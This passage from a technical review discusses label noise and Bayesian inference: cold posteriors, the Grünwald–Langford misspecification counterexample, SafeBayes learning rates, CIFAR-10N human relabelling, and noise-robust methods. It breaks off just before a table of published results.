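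This reversal is some of the best evidence that averaging over weights helps with wrong labels, because cooling concentrates the posterior on fewer networks and made the results worse. The 1,000-image example suggests why cooling hurts. When only the likelihood is tempered, memorisation has a log-likelihood advantage of 500/T, which is 167 at T = 3, 500 at T = 1 and 50,000 at T = 0.01. A prior that could just outweigh the advantage at T = 1 would be far too weak at T = 0.01.

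The same arithmetic weakens one of Aitchison's inferences. He concludes that cold posteriors are unlikely to be compensating for a bad prior over weights, because if they were, adding label noise should have little effect. But tempering the likelihood favours memorisation more strongly regardless of why it helped on clean data, so the reversal would probably occur under either explanation.

Aitchison's results also agree only partly with those of Kapoor and colleagues, who found that tempering helped at every noise level. This may be because Kapoor and colleagues' grid includes two temperatures above 1, which might have worked best under heavy noise. Differences in augmentation could also matter.

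In *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, Adlam, Snoek and Smith (2020) ran a cleaner test using Gaussian process regression, which allows exact inference. They generated 100 data points with a noise standard deviation of 0.1 and fitted them with the correct prior over functions. When the model also had the correct noise level, a temperature of T = 1 gave the best test likelihood. When it assumed a standard deviation of 1, a temperature below 1 was best, and when it assumed 0.01, a temperature above 1 was best. Tempering therefore did compensate for a wrong likelihood in this experiment. In regression, lowering T is equivalent to shrinking both the assumed noise variance and the scale of the prior, so tuning T on a validation set is a form of empirical Bayes, which estimates the prior from the data.

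Adlam and colleagues stress that there is no direct equivalent for classification. Lowering T still makes the model assume less label noise, as expected. In one two-class example, the probability that two labels of the same input would differ fell from 2% at T = 1 to about 0.4% at T = 0.01. But the cold posterior isn't always the exact posterior of some other sensible model, so the theorem about the posterior predictive doesn't automatically apply to it.

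Pitas and Arbel (2023), in *The Fine Print on Tempered Posteriors*, dispute that temperature simply repairs the likelihood or the prior. They used the Laplace approximation, which trains one network normally and then places a Gaussian around its weights. As the temperature falls, the Gaussian shrinks to that single network. On four image datasets, the lowest temperature almost always gave the best accuracy, so averaging over weights generally didn't improve accuracy. Higher temperatures could improve calibration, the match between stated confidence and accuracy, but generally led to more errors.

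To support their main objection, Pitas and Arbel trained ten networks on each dataset, with similar training and test errors, and placed a Gaussian around each. At some temperatures T, test accuracy varied widely among the ten, although the data, prior and likelihood were identical. If T corrected only for the noise level, it should have worked equally well for all of them. Pitas and Arbel attribute the variation to differences in the shape of the loss around each solution. This shows that T also compensates for the approximation. The result doesn't show that the likelihood was right, and none of these experiments added label noise.

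They also argue that Bayesian inference doesn't guarantee good accuracy on a particular test set. This is consistent with the optimality theorem, which guarantees performance only on average.

### Variational approximations to the weight posterior

Sampling is slow. Kapoor and colleagues' SGLD runs took about ten hours each. Variational inference instead fits a distribution q(w), usually a Gaussian with a separate mean and variance for each weight and no correlations between them. This is the mean-field approximation. With a temperature, its objective is

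$$\mathbb E_{q(w)}\big[\log p(D\mid w)\big]-T\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\big).$$

At T = 1, this is the ELBO. Sun and colleagues multiply VRI's KL term by 0.001, which plays the same role as T, although their q describes a correction for each example rather than the weights.

The KL term gives variational training some resistance to memorisation, because fitting an arbitrary exception requires precise weights and the KL term penalises precision. With a standard normal prior, narrowing one weight's standard deviation from 0.1 to 0.01 adds a penalty of 2.3. In the 1,000-image example, memorising a wrong label improved the fit by about 2.5, so the penalty would outweigh the improvement if memorisation required that much extra precision in two weights. At T = 0.001, the penalty per weight falls to 0.0023 and the resistance largely disappears.

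The mean-field approximation also distorts the posterior. *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (Odgers, Riegler and colleagues, 2026) shows that its well-known tendency to understate uncertainty holds for the weights but not necessarily for the predictions. If two input features are always identical, the data determine only the sum of their weights. With 100 observations, unit noise and a standard normal prior, the exact posterior variance is 0.50 for each weight and 0.010 for the sum. The mean-field variances are 0.0099 for each weight and 0.020 for the sum, so the variance is about fifty times too small for each weight and twice too large for the prediction. For linear regression, Odgers and colleagues prove that the mean-field predictive variance is too high on average for inputs like the training data. Cooling can correct this, which gives another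 explanation for cold posteriors that is unrelated to labels.

The latest comparison, *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin, 2026), supports that explanation. It covers seven approximations with four families of priors on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, without data augmentation. The choice of prior made little difference. The two mean-field methods improved markedly at temperatures below 1 but were the least accurate even at their best temperatures. Particle methods, which train several networks and push them apart, were much less sensitive to temperature and often matched or beat ordinary training. Cheng and colleagues recommend choosing the approximation first and then tuning the temperature on validation data. They added no label noise and tried no temperature above 1, so their experiments can't show whether the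 same advice holds for corrupted labels.

Yang and colleagues did train on corrupted labels, using IVON, one of the two mean-field methods that Cheng and colleagues found weak. In logistic regression with a fixed posterior variance, they prove that each variational gradient step equals an ordinary step with the label shifted by

$$\varepsilon=\sigma(m)-\mathbb E_q[\sigma(f)],$$

where f is the uncertain logit, m is its mean and σ is the logistic function. For neural networks, the result is approximate. In the photograph example, let the mean logit correspond to a probability of 0.9 for dog, with a standard deviation of 2. The average probability is then 0.80, so ε is 0.10. The pull of the wrong label "cat" falls from 0.90 to 0.80, whereas the hidden-label model cut it to 0.21. If the label were "dog", its pull would double from 0.10 to 0.20. The shift depends on how uncertain the network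 is about the image, not on whether the label contradicts it.

The reported gains are nevertheless large. On CIFAR-100 with 20% pair noise, IVON's accuracy was 9.1 points above the best result for label smoothing, which mixes every label with a uniform distribution. It was 13.3 points above sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which seeks weights whose neighbours also have low loss. On Clothing1M, IVON beat label smoothing and was about level with SAM. Learned variances worked better than fixed ones on all three noisy versions of CIFAR-100, so the benefit doesn't come only from adding random noise to the weights.

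On CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues used the same IVON settings at every noise level and gave the KL term its full Bayesian weight. This supports the unaided Bayesian argument better than a search over temperatures would. However, IVON used a different learning-rate schedule from the other methods on CIFAR-10, and on CIFAR-100 Yang and colleagues tuned every method's settings separately for each kind of noise. They didn't compare IVON with a noise model or with DivideMix.

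One CIFAR-10 test, described in the paper as data-dependent, gives each class its own error rate, so the noise is class-dependent in this report's terms. At the two highest noise levels, where on average 67.5% and 77.5% of labels are wrong, the competing methods' accuracy fell to around 10%, which is chance. IVON still learned, and its lead was largest here, sometimes around 50 points. But at the lower of these two levels about a third of the labels are still correct, and networks that memorise wrong labels usually stay above chance, so the competing methods may have failed to train rather than memorised the wrong labels.

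Label noise can also distort estimates of a Bayesian neural network's epistemic uncertainty, which are supposed to identify inputs where more data would help. In principle, wrong labels should raise only aleatoric uncertainty. Toure and Stephens injected label noise into the training data of variational networks and found that the standard epistemic measure responded to it as well. They propose a measure that divides the variance of each class's probability across sampled networks by twice its mean, then sums over classes. This measure was less sensitive to the noise when they trained the whole network as a Bayesian model, but both measures deteriorated substantially when they started from a pretrained network. A high epistemic score may therefore partly reflect corrupted labels.

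## A counterexample in which the assumed noise is wrong

A wrong likelihood may explain why tempering helped in several of the experiments with Bayesian neural networks. Those experiments can't show how much harm a wrong noise model does by itself, because the priors over weights and the approximations were imperfect too. Grünwald and Langford (2007), in *Suboptimal behavior of Bayes and MDL in classification under misspecification*, removed these other causes with an example, first published in 2004, in which inference is exact and the best classifier can have a high prior probability. Bayes' rule still leads to worse classifiers, however much data arrives.

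In the counterexample, the model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its unknowns gives the process that produced the data. The optimality theorem for the posterior predictive assumes that some setting does. Jewson (2026) notes in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* that in models with finitely many parameters, the influence of the prior fades as data accumulate, but the effect of misspecification generally does not.

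### A single flip rate and the description length rule

The modeller starts with a list of classifiers c₀, c₁, c₂ and so on, each of which assigns every input to class 0 or class 1, and gives each classifier a prior probability P(c). Bayes' rule also needs a probability for the labels. The usual choice is to assume that the recorded label ỹ matches the classifier's output except when it flips, which happens with the same probability θ for every input. If a classifier disagrees with k of the m recorded labels, their likelihood is

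$$\theta^{k}(1-\theta)^{m-k}.$$

This is symmetric noise with an unknown rate, so θ gets a prior too, for example a uniform one between 0 and 0.5.

Minus the base-2 logarithm of a probability is a number of bits, and in bits the comparison between classifiers becomes simple addition. The best θ for a classifier is the share e = k/m of labels that it gets wrong. With that θ, the labels cost m·H(e) bits, where

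$$H(e)=-e\log_2 e-(1-e)\log_2(1-e)$$

is the binary entropy. It is 0 for a classifier with no errors, 0.722 for one that is wrong 20% of the time, and 1 for a coin toss. Up to small terms, the most probable classifier is the one that minimises

$$\log_2\frac{1}{P(c)}+m\,H(e).$$

This is the minimum description length (MDL) rule. The formula gives the length of a message that reproduces the recorded labels for someone who already has the inputs. The first part of the message names the classifier, and the second lists the labels it gets wrong. A classifier with a prior probability of 1/1,024 takes 10 bits to name.

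### Easy and hard inputs

Grünwald and Langford give several versions of their example. In the one closest to label noise, c₀ gives the true class of every input, and the model's only mistake is the assumption of a constant flip rate. With one choice of numbers, the data arise as follows:

1. A fair coin decides the true class y.
2. The input is hard with probability 0.7 and easy otherwise.
3. On an easy input, the recorded label is always correct. On a hard one, it is wrong with probability 2/7, or about 29%.
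4. The input is an infinite row of bits, x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on. The bit x₀ equals the true class. On an easy input, all the other bits equal it too. On a hard input, each of the others is a separate coin toss.

Each classifier cᵢ outputs the single bit xᵢ. The good classifier c₀ disagrees with the recorded label on 0.7 × 2/7 = 20% of inputs. Every other classifier is right on easy inputs and wrong on half of the hard ones, so its error rate is 35%. The average flip rate is 0.2, but no input has that rate.

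The prior has to decay slowly along the list. One suitable prior puts the bad classifiers into groups of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, assigns a total probability of about 1/*a*² to group *a*, and divides it equally among the group's 2^*a* members. Identifying a classifier in group *a* then takes about *a* + 2 log₂ *a* bits. The good classifier can have any fixed prior probability above zero, such as one half.

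### Counting the bits

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 examples, about 7,000 of them hard. Specifying the good classifier takes about one bit, and encoding its errors takes 10,000 × 0.722, or about 7,220 bits.

Any particular bad classifier has only a 2⁻⁷⁰⁰⁰ chance of matching the recorded labels on all the hard examples. But the list is infinite, and one of roughly the first 2⁷⁰⁰⁰ will match them. It also matches every easy example, so it makes no errors on the training data and its second part takes no bits. Naming it takes about 7,026 bits, roughly 190 fewer than the total for the good classifier. In the posterior, this bad classifier is therefore about 2¹⁹⁰ times as probable as the good one.

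Chance can shift these totals by several dozen bits, but more data widens the gap. With a million examples, the bad classifier leads by about 21,900 bits, while the chance variation is only ten times as large as before. The leading classifier changes as data arrive, because each leader did well on earlier hard inputs by chance and gets half of the new ones wrong. Another classifier from further down the list then replaces it.

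The good classifier needs 0.722 bits per example, and the lucky one needs as many bits as the share of hard inputs, here 0.70. The lucky one needs fewer bits as long as fewer than 72.2% of inputs are hard. Its error rate is half the share of hard inputs, so the most probable classifier can have an error rate of almost 0.361. In this version, it also gets the true class wrong about 36% of the time, although c₀ is always right. Grünwald and Langford prove a general result for any best error rate μ between 0 and 0.5. For any μ′ from μ up to H(μ)/2, there is a single fixed source of data on which the most probable classifier has error rate μ′, with a probability that approaches one as the sample grows. The difference between μ and H(μ)/2 is largest at μ = 0.2.

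Knowing the average flip rate would not prevent the failure. Suppose the modeller fixes θ at 0.2, so that each wrong label lowers a classifier's log probability by two bits more than a right one. The good classifier then loses 0.4 bits per example for its errors. The bad classifier that loses the fewest bits gets a fifth of the hard training labels wrong. For each hard example, it loses 0.28 bits for the coincidence and 0.40 for its errors, a total of 0.68. Averaged over all examples, this loss is less than 0.4 if fewer than 59% of inputs are hard, so bad classifiers with error rates up to about 0.295 can still be the most probable.

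### Averaging over all the classifiers

A full Bayesian would take a vote of all the classifiers, weighted by their posterior probabilities, instead of picking the most probable one. Grünwald and Langford prove that this can fail too, using an example with different numbers. In this version, 40% of inputs are hard, and on these every bit, including x₀, is unrelated to the recorded label. On easy inputs x₀ always matches the label, so c₀ still has an error rate of 0.2. The bad bits share a fault that makes them all wrong together on just under 9.8% of easy inputs.

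Naming a bad classifier that matches all the hard training labels takes 0.4 bits per example, and encoding its errors on the easy ones takes almost 0.322 more. The total is just below 0.722, so the bad classifiers again get nearly all the posterior probability. On hard inputs, no classifier can do better than chance. On easy inputs with the common fault, the bad classifiers all predict the same wrong answer, and c₀ has too little weight to change the average's prediction. The error rate of the average is therefore 0.4 × 0.5 plus 0.6 × 0.098, or nearly 0.259. Grünwald and Langford suspect that the full average can do as badly as the most probable classifier, at 0.36, but they have no proof.

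They do prove a limit on the Bayesian average's error rate. Whenever the average picks the wrong label, it has given the recorded label a probability of at most one half, so its log loss is at least one bit. Over a long sequence of predictions, its total log loss can't be much higher than that of c₀, so its mistakes per example can't exceed H(μ) in the long run. At μ = 0.2 the limit is 0.72, which is too high to be useful, but at μ = 0.01 it is 0.08.

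### The exact worst case

The 2007 paper left open how badly the MDL rule can do. Zhu and Srebro (2025), in *Quantifying Overfitting along the Regularization Path for Two-Part-Code MDL in Supervised Classification*, answered this exactly. If the best classifier has error rate L, the worst possible error rate in the limit of unlimited data is

$$1-2^{-H(L)}.$$

This is 0.39 for L = 0.2 and about 0.054 for L = 0.01. The second value is more than five times the best rate, and the ratio has no upper limit as L approaches zero.

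The formula follows from the number of bits needed to identify a classifier that fits the training data by chance. If a classifier has a true error rate q, the chance that it makes no mistakes on m examples is (1 − q)^m. Finding one that does so takes a list of about (1 − q)^(−m) classifiers, and identifying it on that list takes −log₂(1 − q) bits per example. This lucky classifier takes fewer bits than the best one if −log₂(1 − q) < H(L), that is, if q < 1 − 2^(−H(L)). For the other direction, Zhu and Srebro show that with high probability, the length of each listed classifier's name limits how far its training error can fall below its true error, so the rule can't select a classifier with q above this bound.

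Their construction has no easy or hard inputs. Each bad bit is wrong with the same probability on every example, independently of the others given the label. This makes a perfect match by chance more likely. At an error rate of 0.35, the probability that a bad bit matches the label on all n examples is about 2^(−0.62n), compared with 2^(−0.70n) when all the errors fall on hard inputs.

The construction is also further from label noise. A majority vote over the infinitely many bits would predict every recorded label, so the labels are not random once the whole input is known. The rule fails because no classifier in the list takes such a vote. A full Bayesian average in effect takes one, and would probably do much better on these data. An error of 0.39 is therefore the worst case for selecting one classifier, and Grünwald and Langford's version is the better guide to the effects of a wrong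 noise model.

### Changing the weight of the prior

Zhu and Srebro also multiply the cost of the name by a factor λ, so that the rule minimises

$$\lambda\log_2\frac{1}{P(c)}+m\,H(e).$$

Dividing this by λ shows that λ is the temperature of a tempered likelihood, so values below 1 correspond to cold posteriors. Their formulas give these worst cases when the best error rate is 0.2:

| λ | Worst error rate with unlimited data |
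|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.63 |
| 1 (Bayes' rule) | 0.39 |
| 2 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 0.21 |
| Growing in proportion to √m | 0.20 |

With λ = 0.5, the result can be worse than guessing when the best error rate is above 11%. As λ approaches zero, the worst-case error rate approaches 1. No fixed λ removes the problem completely, but a λ that grows with the sample size m does, if it grows more slowly than m/log m. If λ grows in proportion to m with a large enough constant, the prior can overwhelm the data, and the error rate can approach one half.

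This is the reverse of what usually helped on clean image datasets, but it agrees with Aitchison's results on corrupted labels. The worst cases are taken over all priors on a countable list, but particular priors can do better. Zhu and Srebro cite a result by Manoj and Srebro (2023) for a prior based on the length of the shortest program that computes a classifier. Even as λ approaches zero, the worst case under that prior is only 1 − 2^(−H(L)), the same as for the worst prior at λ = 1.

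### When the noise model is right

Bayes' rule no longer fails if labels flip at the same rate for every input. Suppose the flip rate in the first example is 0.2 on both easy and hard inputs. A bad classifier that matches all the hard training labels still disagrees with a fifth of the easy ones, because its bit equals the true class there but the recorded label has flipped. Specifying this classifier now takes 0.70 bits per example and encoding its errors takes 0.33, for a total of 1.03. The good classifier still takes 0.722 bits, so it has the higher posterior probability.

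A theorem by Doob (1949), which Grünwald and Langford cite, covers the general case. For a countable list of classifiers, if some classifier and flip rate describe the data correctly and have positive prior probability, the posterior almost surely concentrates on that classifier.

Zhu and Srebro show that when the noise is correctly specified, the error rate of the MDL rule with λ = 1 approaches the best rate L on each particular problem. But at any sample size, the rule is still clearly worse than L on some problems, even among those in which the best classifier has the same prior probability. The limit of this worst-case error is at most 2L(1 − L), which is 0.32 for L = 0.2, but they don't know whether this bound is tight.

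### Is the example too artificial?

Grünwald and Langford report that several people called their learning problem "unnatural", and they agree that nobody is likely to meet it in practice. Each input has infinitely many coin tosses, each with its own classifier, which makes it unlike real data such as photographs. They present the result as a reason to find out which kinds of misspecification are harmful, and say they don't mean to show that Bayesian inference is bad.

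The result also depends on the prior. If the probability of the k-th classifier falls like 1/k² instead of roughly 1/k, naming a lucky classifier takes twice as many bits, and the limit drops from H(μ)/2 to H(μ)/4. At μ = 0.2 this is 0.18, below the best error rate, so the argument no longer works. It still works at μ = 0.01, where the limit is 0.020. For any power of k, the failure returns when μ is small enough.

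It would be wrong to conclude that the modeller simply chose a bad prior. Grünwald and Langford let the prior itself choose which classifier is the good one, by drawing a number j from P and swapping the roles of x₀ and x_j. The prior is then exactly right about which classifier is best, and the failure occurs whichever one it is. Nor do the data and the prior lack the necessary information. Another rule that uses the same prior, the Occam's razor bound, minimises

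$$e+\sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(c)}+\ln m}{2m}}$$

and always approaches the best error rate. In the first example, the lucky classifier has no training errors but a penalty of about 0.49, while the good one has an error rate of 0.20 and a penalty close to zero.

The counterexample needs infinitely many classifiers. With a finite list, Bayes' rule eventually finds the best one, but it can do badly until the number of training examples exceeds roughly the base-2 logarithm of the number of classifiers. This may be the more relevant case for neural networks, which can fit random labels on their whole training set. It is unknown whether their priors give such fits as much probability as the prior in the counterexample does.

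### Modelling noise that depends on the input

A better noise model would fix this. In the first example, two flip rates would be enough, one for easy inputs and one for hard ones. Encoding the good classifier's errors would then take no bits on easy inputs and H(2/7) = 0.863 bits on each hard one, an average of 0.604 bits per example. This is less than the 0.70 bits needed to specify a lucky classifier, so Bayes' rule would select the good one.

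But the modeller has to know that the inputs come in two kinds and how to tell them apart. Grünwald and Langford doubt that anyone can model every way noise might depend on the input. Some Bayesian methods for decision trees come close to doing so, because they estimate a separate noise rate in each leaf, and trees of unlimited depth can represent any relation between inputs and labels. However, the resulting model is much larger and may need far more data. A model this flexible can learn to predict the recorded labels, but it may still fail to recover the true classes, because one noisy label per input does not identify T(x).

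A more technical repair is to add every weighted mixture of the model's members to the model. Existing theorems suggest that Bayes' rule then converges to the mixture with the lowest log loss, but this mixture may classify badly. Grünwald and Langford construct a case with three classifiers, each with an error rate of one third. On every example, one classifier is right and the other two share an answer chosen by a coin toss. The mixture with the lowest log loss weights the three equally, which lowers the loss from 0.92 to 0.79 bits. It always predicts the answer shared by those two, so its error rate is one half.

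### Adjusting the learning rate

Another option is to keep the wrong model and temper the likelihood, raising it to a power η = 1/λ below 1 so that the data count for less. Statisticians call the result a generalised posterior and η its learning rate. When the bad classifiers have an error rate of 0.35, a learning rate of 0.5 is low enough, since the worst-case error rate for λ = 2 is 0.27. When their error rate is 0.25, a learning rate of 0.5 is too high for some sets of bad classifiers. The right learning rate depends on the data source, which the modeller doesn't know.

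Jewson reviews several ways to set the learning rate. Many are designed to give credible intervals the right coverage rather than to choose a better classifier. In the linear regressions of *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020), the choice of method had little effect on the squared error of the estimates and mainly changed the spread of the posterior. Jewson also describes posteriors that replace the log-likelihood with another loss, such as the number of misclassified examples. Using that number would not help here, because for a fixed flip rate the log-likelihood is already a constant minus a multiple of it.

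SafeBayes, which Grünwald proposed in 2012, chooses η for prediction. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, tested it on a regression problem that resembles the easy and hard inputs. The method tries a grid of learning rates. For each one, it goes through the data in order, computes the generalised posterior from the examples so far, and scores it on the next example. The score is the average log loss of a single setting θ of all the model's unknowns, drawn from the generalised posterior p_η:

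$$\sum_i \mathbb E_{\theta\sim p_\eta(\cdot\mid D_{i-1})}\big[-\log p(\tilde y_i\mid x_i,\theta)\big].$$

SafeBayes picks the η with the lowest total.

An ordinary Bayesian score averages the probabilities first and then takes the logarithm. When the model is wrong, a mixture of bad parameter settings can have a lower log loss than the best single setting, so choosing η by this score tends to give a value close to 1. SafeBayes scores each setting separately, so it favours a posterior concentrated on settings that predict well individually.

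*Better predictions when models are wrong or underspecified* (van Ommen, 2015) describes the main experiments in detail. In them, the outcome depends on four of 50 or 100 candidate variables. The model assumes the same amount of noise everywhere, but about half of the data points, chosen by coin toss, are noiseless and sit at zero. These points lie exactly on the correct regression line, yet they cause standard Bayes to overfit. For roughly the first 100 observations, the squared prediction error of standard Bayes was about three times that of the best model. SafeBayes chose a learning rate near 0.4 and needed only about twice as much data as when the model was correct, as expected when half the points carry no information. With 100 candidate variables instead of 50, standard Bayes took much longer to recover, while SafeBayes was hardly affected. These figures are averages over 30 simulated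 datasets.

When the model was correct, standard Bayes did very well, and SafeBayes did slightly worse in the experiments that choose among models of different sizes. When the model was wrong, choosing η by maximising the evidence failed, as did cross-validation with log loss, but cross-validation with squared error worked. With the wrong model, the Bayesian mixture had also outperformed the best single model after about 90 observations, by a margin that had a probability below e⁻³⁰ under van Ommen's own model and prior. Such a margin is a sign that the model is wrong, but the best single model is known only in a simulation.

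These experiments show that the failure doesn't require infinitely many classifiers, but van Ommen concedes that the data were "very 'evilly chosen'" and that nobody knows how often similar cases occur in practice. *Safe-Bayesian Generalized Linear Regression* (de Heide, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2019) reports two real datasets on which standard Bayesian regression does clearly worse than a generalised posterior with a suitable learning rate η. It also gives an artificial example in which standard Bayesian logistic regression fails, which is the closest of these tests to classification with noisy labels. For generalised linear models, a family that includes logistic regression, the paper shows that some η above zero makes the posterior concentrate near the best member of the model, even when the noise is badly misspecified. For this result to hold, the outcome variable must have exponentially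 small tails, which class labels always do.

Neither SafeBayes paper tests a deep network, and the basic algorithm would be hard to apply to one because it computes a new posterior after every example for every learning rate on the grid. With the 25 learning rates in van Ommen's main experiments and the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, it would have to compute 1.25 million posteriors, each of which could take hours to sample.

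## Human labelling errors in CIFAR, and methods that do not model the noise

Grünwald and Langford chose their data so that a wrong noise model would fail. Testing noise models on the mistakes people actually make requires images with both human labels and trusted ones. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) introduced two such datasets, CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, relabelled the training images of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and the paper treats the original labels as the true ones. Researchers can use these datasets to compare noise models with methods that do not model the noise.

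### How people relabelled the images

Wei and colleagues had three workers label each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, paying three cents per ten images plus a bonus for volume. They did not check the answers against the original labels, and rejected only workers whose answers followed a fixed pattern. For CIFAR-100, one worker labelled each image, first choosing one of 20 groups of classes and then a class within it.

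| Label set | How the label is chosen | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Random 1, 2 and 3 | one worker's label | 17.2%, 18.1%, 17.6% |
| Aggregate | majority vote, or a random pick if all three differ | 9.0% |
| Worst | a wrong label wherever at least one worker gave one | 40.2% |
| CIFAR-100N | the only worker's label | 40.2% |

No real labelling project would produce the Worst set, because picking out the wrong labels requires knowing the true ones. It is still a popular test because the other CIFAR-10N sets are fairly easy.

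If the three workers' errors were independent, all three would be right on about 55.8% of the images. All three were right on 59.8%, so their errors tend to fall on the same images. This could be because some classes are harder than others, which the Dawid–Skene model allows. To test whether the individual image also matters, Wei and colleagues split each true class into five clusters of similar-looking images and counted the wrong labels in each. If the noise depended only on the class, the error patterns of clusters within a class would differ only by chance. The patterns in the human labels clearly differed, and a t-test against artificial class-dependent noise gave p = 1.8 × 10⁻³⁶. The test exaggerates the significance because it reuses the same labels ten times, but a single matrix T is evidently the wrong model for these errors.

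Some photographs in CIFAR-100N show a man holding a flatfish. Their original label is "flatfish", but the workers tend to label them "man". Both labels are reasonable, so a model with exactly one true class per image misspecifies the hidden variable.

Human errors are also harder to learn from than artificial ones. Wei and colleagues generated artificial labels with the same average transition matrix as the human labels. A ResNet-34 trained with cross-entropy reached 86.7% test accuracy on the artificial version of Worst and 77.7% on the human version. It also memorised human errors more readily, probably because people mislabel images that resemble the wrong class.

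### When the likeliest noisy class is also the likeliest true class

Suppose there are two classes and labels flip with probability ρ in either direction. If a photograph shows a dog with probability p, it gets the label "dog" with probability p̃ = (1 − ρ)p + ρ(1 − p). Subtracting one half from both sides gives

$$\tilde p-\tfrac12=(1-2\rho)\left(p-\tfrac12\right).$$

When the noise rate ρ is below one half, the noisy probability p̃ and the true probability p are on the same side of one half. A classifier that learns the noisy probabilities perfectly therefore makes the same decisions as one that knows the true probabilities, and a noise model would not improve them. This holds even if the rate varies from one photograph to the next, provided that dogs and cats share the same rate at each input.

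The argument fails if the two rates differ, as in the earlier example of the ambiguous dog photograph, where 30% of dogs but no cats got the wrong label.

The predicted probabilities are wrong even when the decision is right. At a flip rate of 0.2, none can exceed 0.8, so a clinic that treats patients only when the predicted probability is at least 0.95 would never treat anyone.

*Label Noise: Ignorance Is Bliss* (Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues, 2024) derives the conditions under which noise preserves the most likely class, for any number of classes. For this to hold whatever the true class probabilities are, all wrong labels must be equally likely at each input and less likely than the right one. With ten classes, up to 90% of the labels can then be wrong. If every image clearly belongs to one class, the correct label only needs to be more common than any single wrong one.

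CIFAR-100N violates even this weaker condition for pine trees, shrews and streetcars, where the workers' most common label was wrong. More labels of the same kind would only make a classifier that ignores the noise more confident in the wrong class. A noise model that assumes correct labels outweigh errors, as MIND's theorem does, would also be wrong about these classes.

### How much signal survives the noise

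Zhu and colleagues measure the surviving information by relative signal strength. It compares the lead of the likeliest class over each other class j, with and without noise, and takes the smallest ratio:

$$\mathcal M(x)=\min_j\frac{\max_i\tilde p_i(x)-\tilde p_j(x)}{\max_i p_i(x)-p_j(x)},$$

where 0/0 counts as infinity. Suppose an image certainly belongs to class 2 and gets labels 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. The lead over class 1 shrinks from 1 to 0.3, so the strength is 0.3. With two classes and a shared flip rate, the strength is 1 − 2ρ, or 0.6 at a rate of 0.2. It is zero wherever the noise changes the likeliest class.

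Let R(f) be a classifier's error rate on true labels and R̃(f) its error rate on noisy ones, and let stars mark the lowest achievable values. If the strength exceeds κ on all but a share ε of inputs, then

$$R(f)-R^*\le\varepsilon+\frac1\kappa\big(\tilde R(f)-\tilde R^*\big).$$

Where the signal is strong, choosing a worse class raises the noisy error rate by more than κ times the increase in the true error rate, so a classifier that is nearly optimal on noisy labels must also be nearly optimal on true ones. Where the signal is weak, the bound uses the worst case.

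When a classifier is chosen from a set to make the fewest mistakes on n noisy training labels, and the set contains the best classifier for the noisy labels, its expected excess error is at most about ε + (1/κ)√(V/n), where V measures the set's flexibility. Zhu and colleagues also prove that for K classes, every method has an excess error of at least ε(K − 1)/K plus a term of order (1/κ)√(1/n) on some problem of this kind. In the worst case, no method can do much better than one that ignores the noise.

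This doesn't refute the Bayesian argument, because the worst case covers every noise process with the same ε and κ, and a modeller may know more about the noise than that. The ambiguous dog photograph has a signal strength of zero, yet someone who knows that 30% of dogs get the label "cat" will classify it correctly. But the theorem implies that this knowledge must come from somewhere other than the noisy labels. The upper bound also guarantees nothing for a network flexible enough to memorise its training labels, because V is too large.

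### A linear classifier on frozen features

Zhu and colleagues avoid that problem by not training the network on the noisy labels. They pass each image through DINOv2, a large network pretrained without labels on other images, and record its output. They then fit an ordinary logistic regression from these features to the noisy labels, choosing its settings by cross-validation on the same noisy labels. The regression reached 95.71% accuracy on Worst and 83.17% on CIFAR-100N. ProMix, a sample-selection method, had the best earlier results on the public leaderboard, at 96.34% and 73.79%.

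This accuracy depends on keeping the features frozen. With a smaller DINOv2, the linear classifier scored 91.14% on Worst. When Zhu and colleagues then trained the whole network on the noisy labels, accuracy fell to 67.42%. But the same step on clean labels raised accuracy from 96.09% to 98.23%.

One estimate is that the noise in the Worst labels changes the most likely class on at most 4% of images. It comes from comparing a linear classifier trained on clean labels with one trained on noisy labels, using the same features, so it can't independently confirm the theory.

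Good features do not always make it safe to leave label noise unmodelled. On CIFAR-10 with 50% artificial instance-dependent noise, the DINOv2 classifier reached only 74.67% accuracy. Garg and colleagues reported much higher accuracy for DivideMix and InstanceGM at the same noise rate, although those methods used weaker features.

Rare classes are another weak point. *Rethinking Noise-Robust Training for Frozen Vision Foundation Models* (2026) tested linear classifiers on DINOv2 features of skin photographs from the ISIC2019 collection. With 20% symmetric noise, the score fell from 62.2 to 47.2. A cascade that trains further classifiers only on examples whose labels match an earlier prediction scored 58.4. Part of that gain comes from a more flexible classifier, since a two-stage version of the cascade also gained 4.4 points on clean labels. The large drop is surprising, because symmetric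 noise does not change which class is most likely for an image. A likely reason is that rare classes have too few correct examples. If there are eight diagnoses and one accounts for 1% of images, 20% symmetric noise means that about 78% of the images labelled with that diagnosis are mislabelled.

### Robust losses

A loss function can also cancel symmetric noise without estimating it. Hu and Ma (2026), in *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning*, start from the standard definition of a symmetric loss, one whose values over all K possible labels add up to a constant C, whatever the prediction. If the true class is y and the noise rate is τ, the expected loss on the noisy label is

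$$(1-\tau)L(y)+\frac{\tau}{K-1}\big(C-L(y)\big)=\Big(1-\frac{K\tau}{K-1}\Big)L(y)+\text{constant}.$$

Minimising the noisy loss also minimises the clean one as long as the factor in front of L(y) is positive. This factor is also the relative signal strength under symmetric noise.

Absolute error, 1 minus the probability of the recorded label, is symmetric, but cross-entropy isn't. For the dog photograph labelled "cat", the gradient on the dog logit has size 0.09 with absolute error, 0.90 with cross-entropy and 0.21 with the hidden-label model. Absolute error's gradient is just as small when the label is right and the classifier is wrong, so training is slow. Hu and Ma construct losses that meet looser conditions and are easier to train with. On Worst, the better of their two losses reached 81.95% accuracy, compared with 61.82% for cross-entropy.

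### Published results on the same labels

The table gives test accuracy (%) after training on clean or human labels. The first five rows come from Wei and colleagues, the next two from Hu and Ma, and the last three from Zhu and colleagues.

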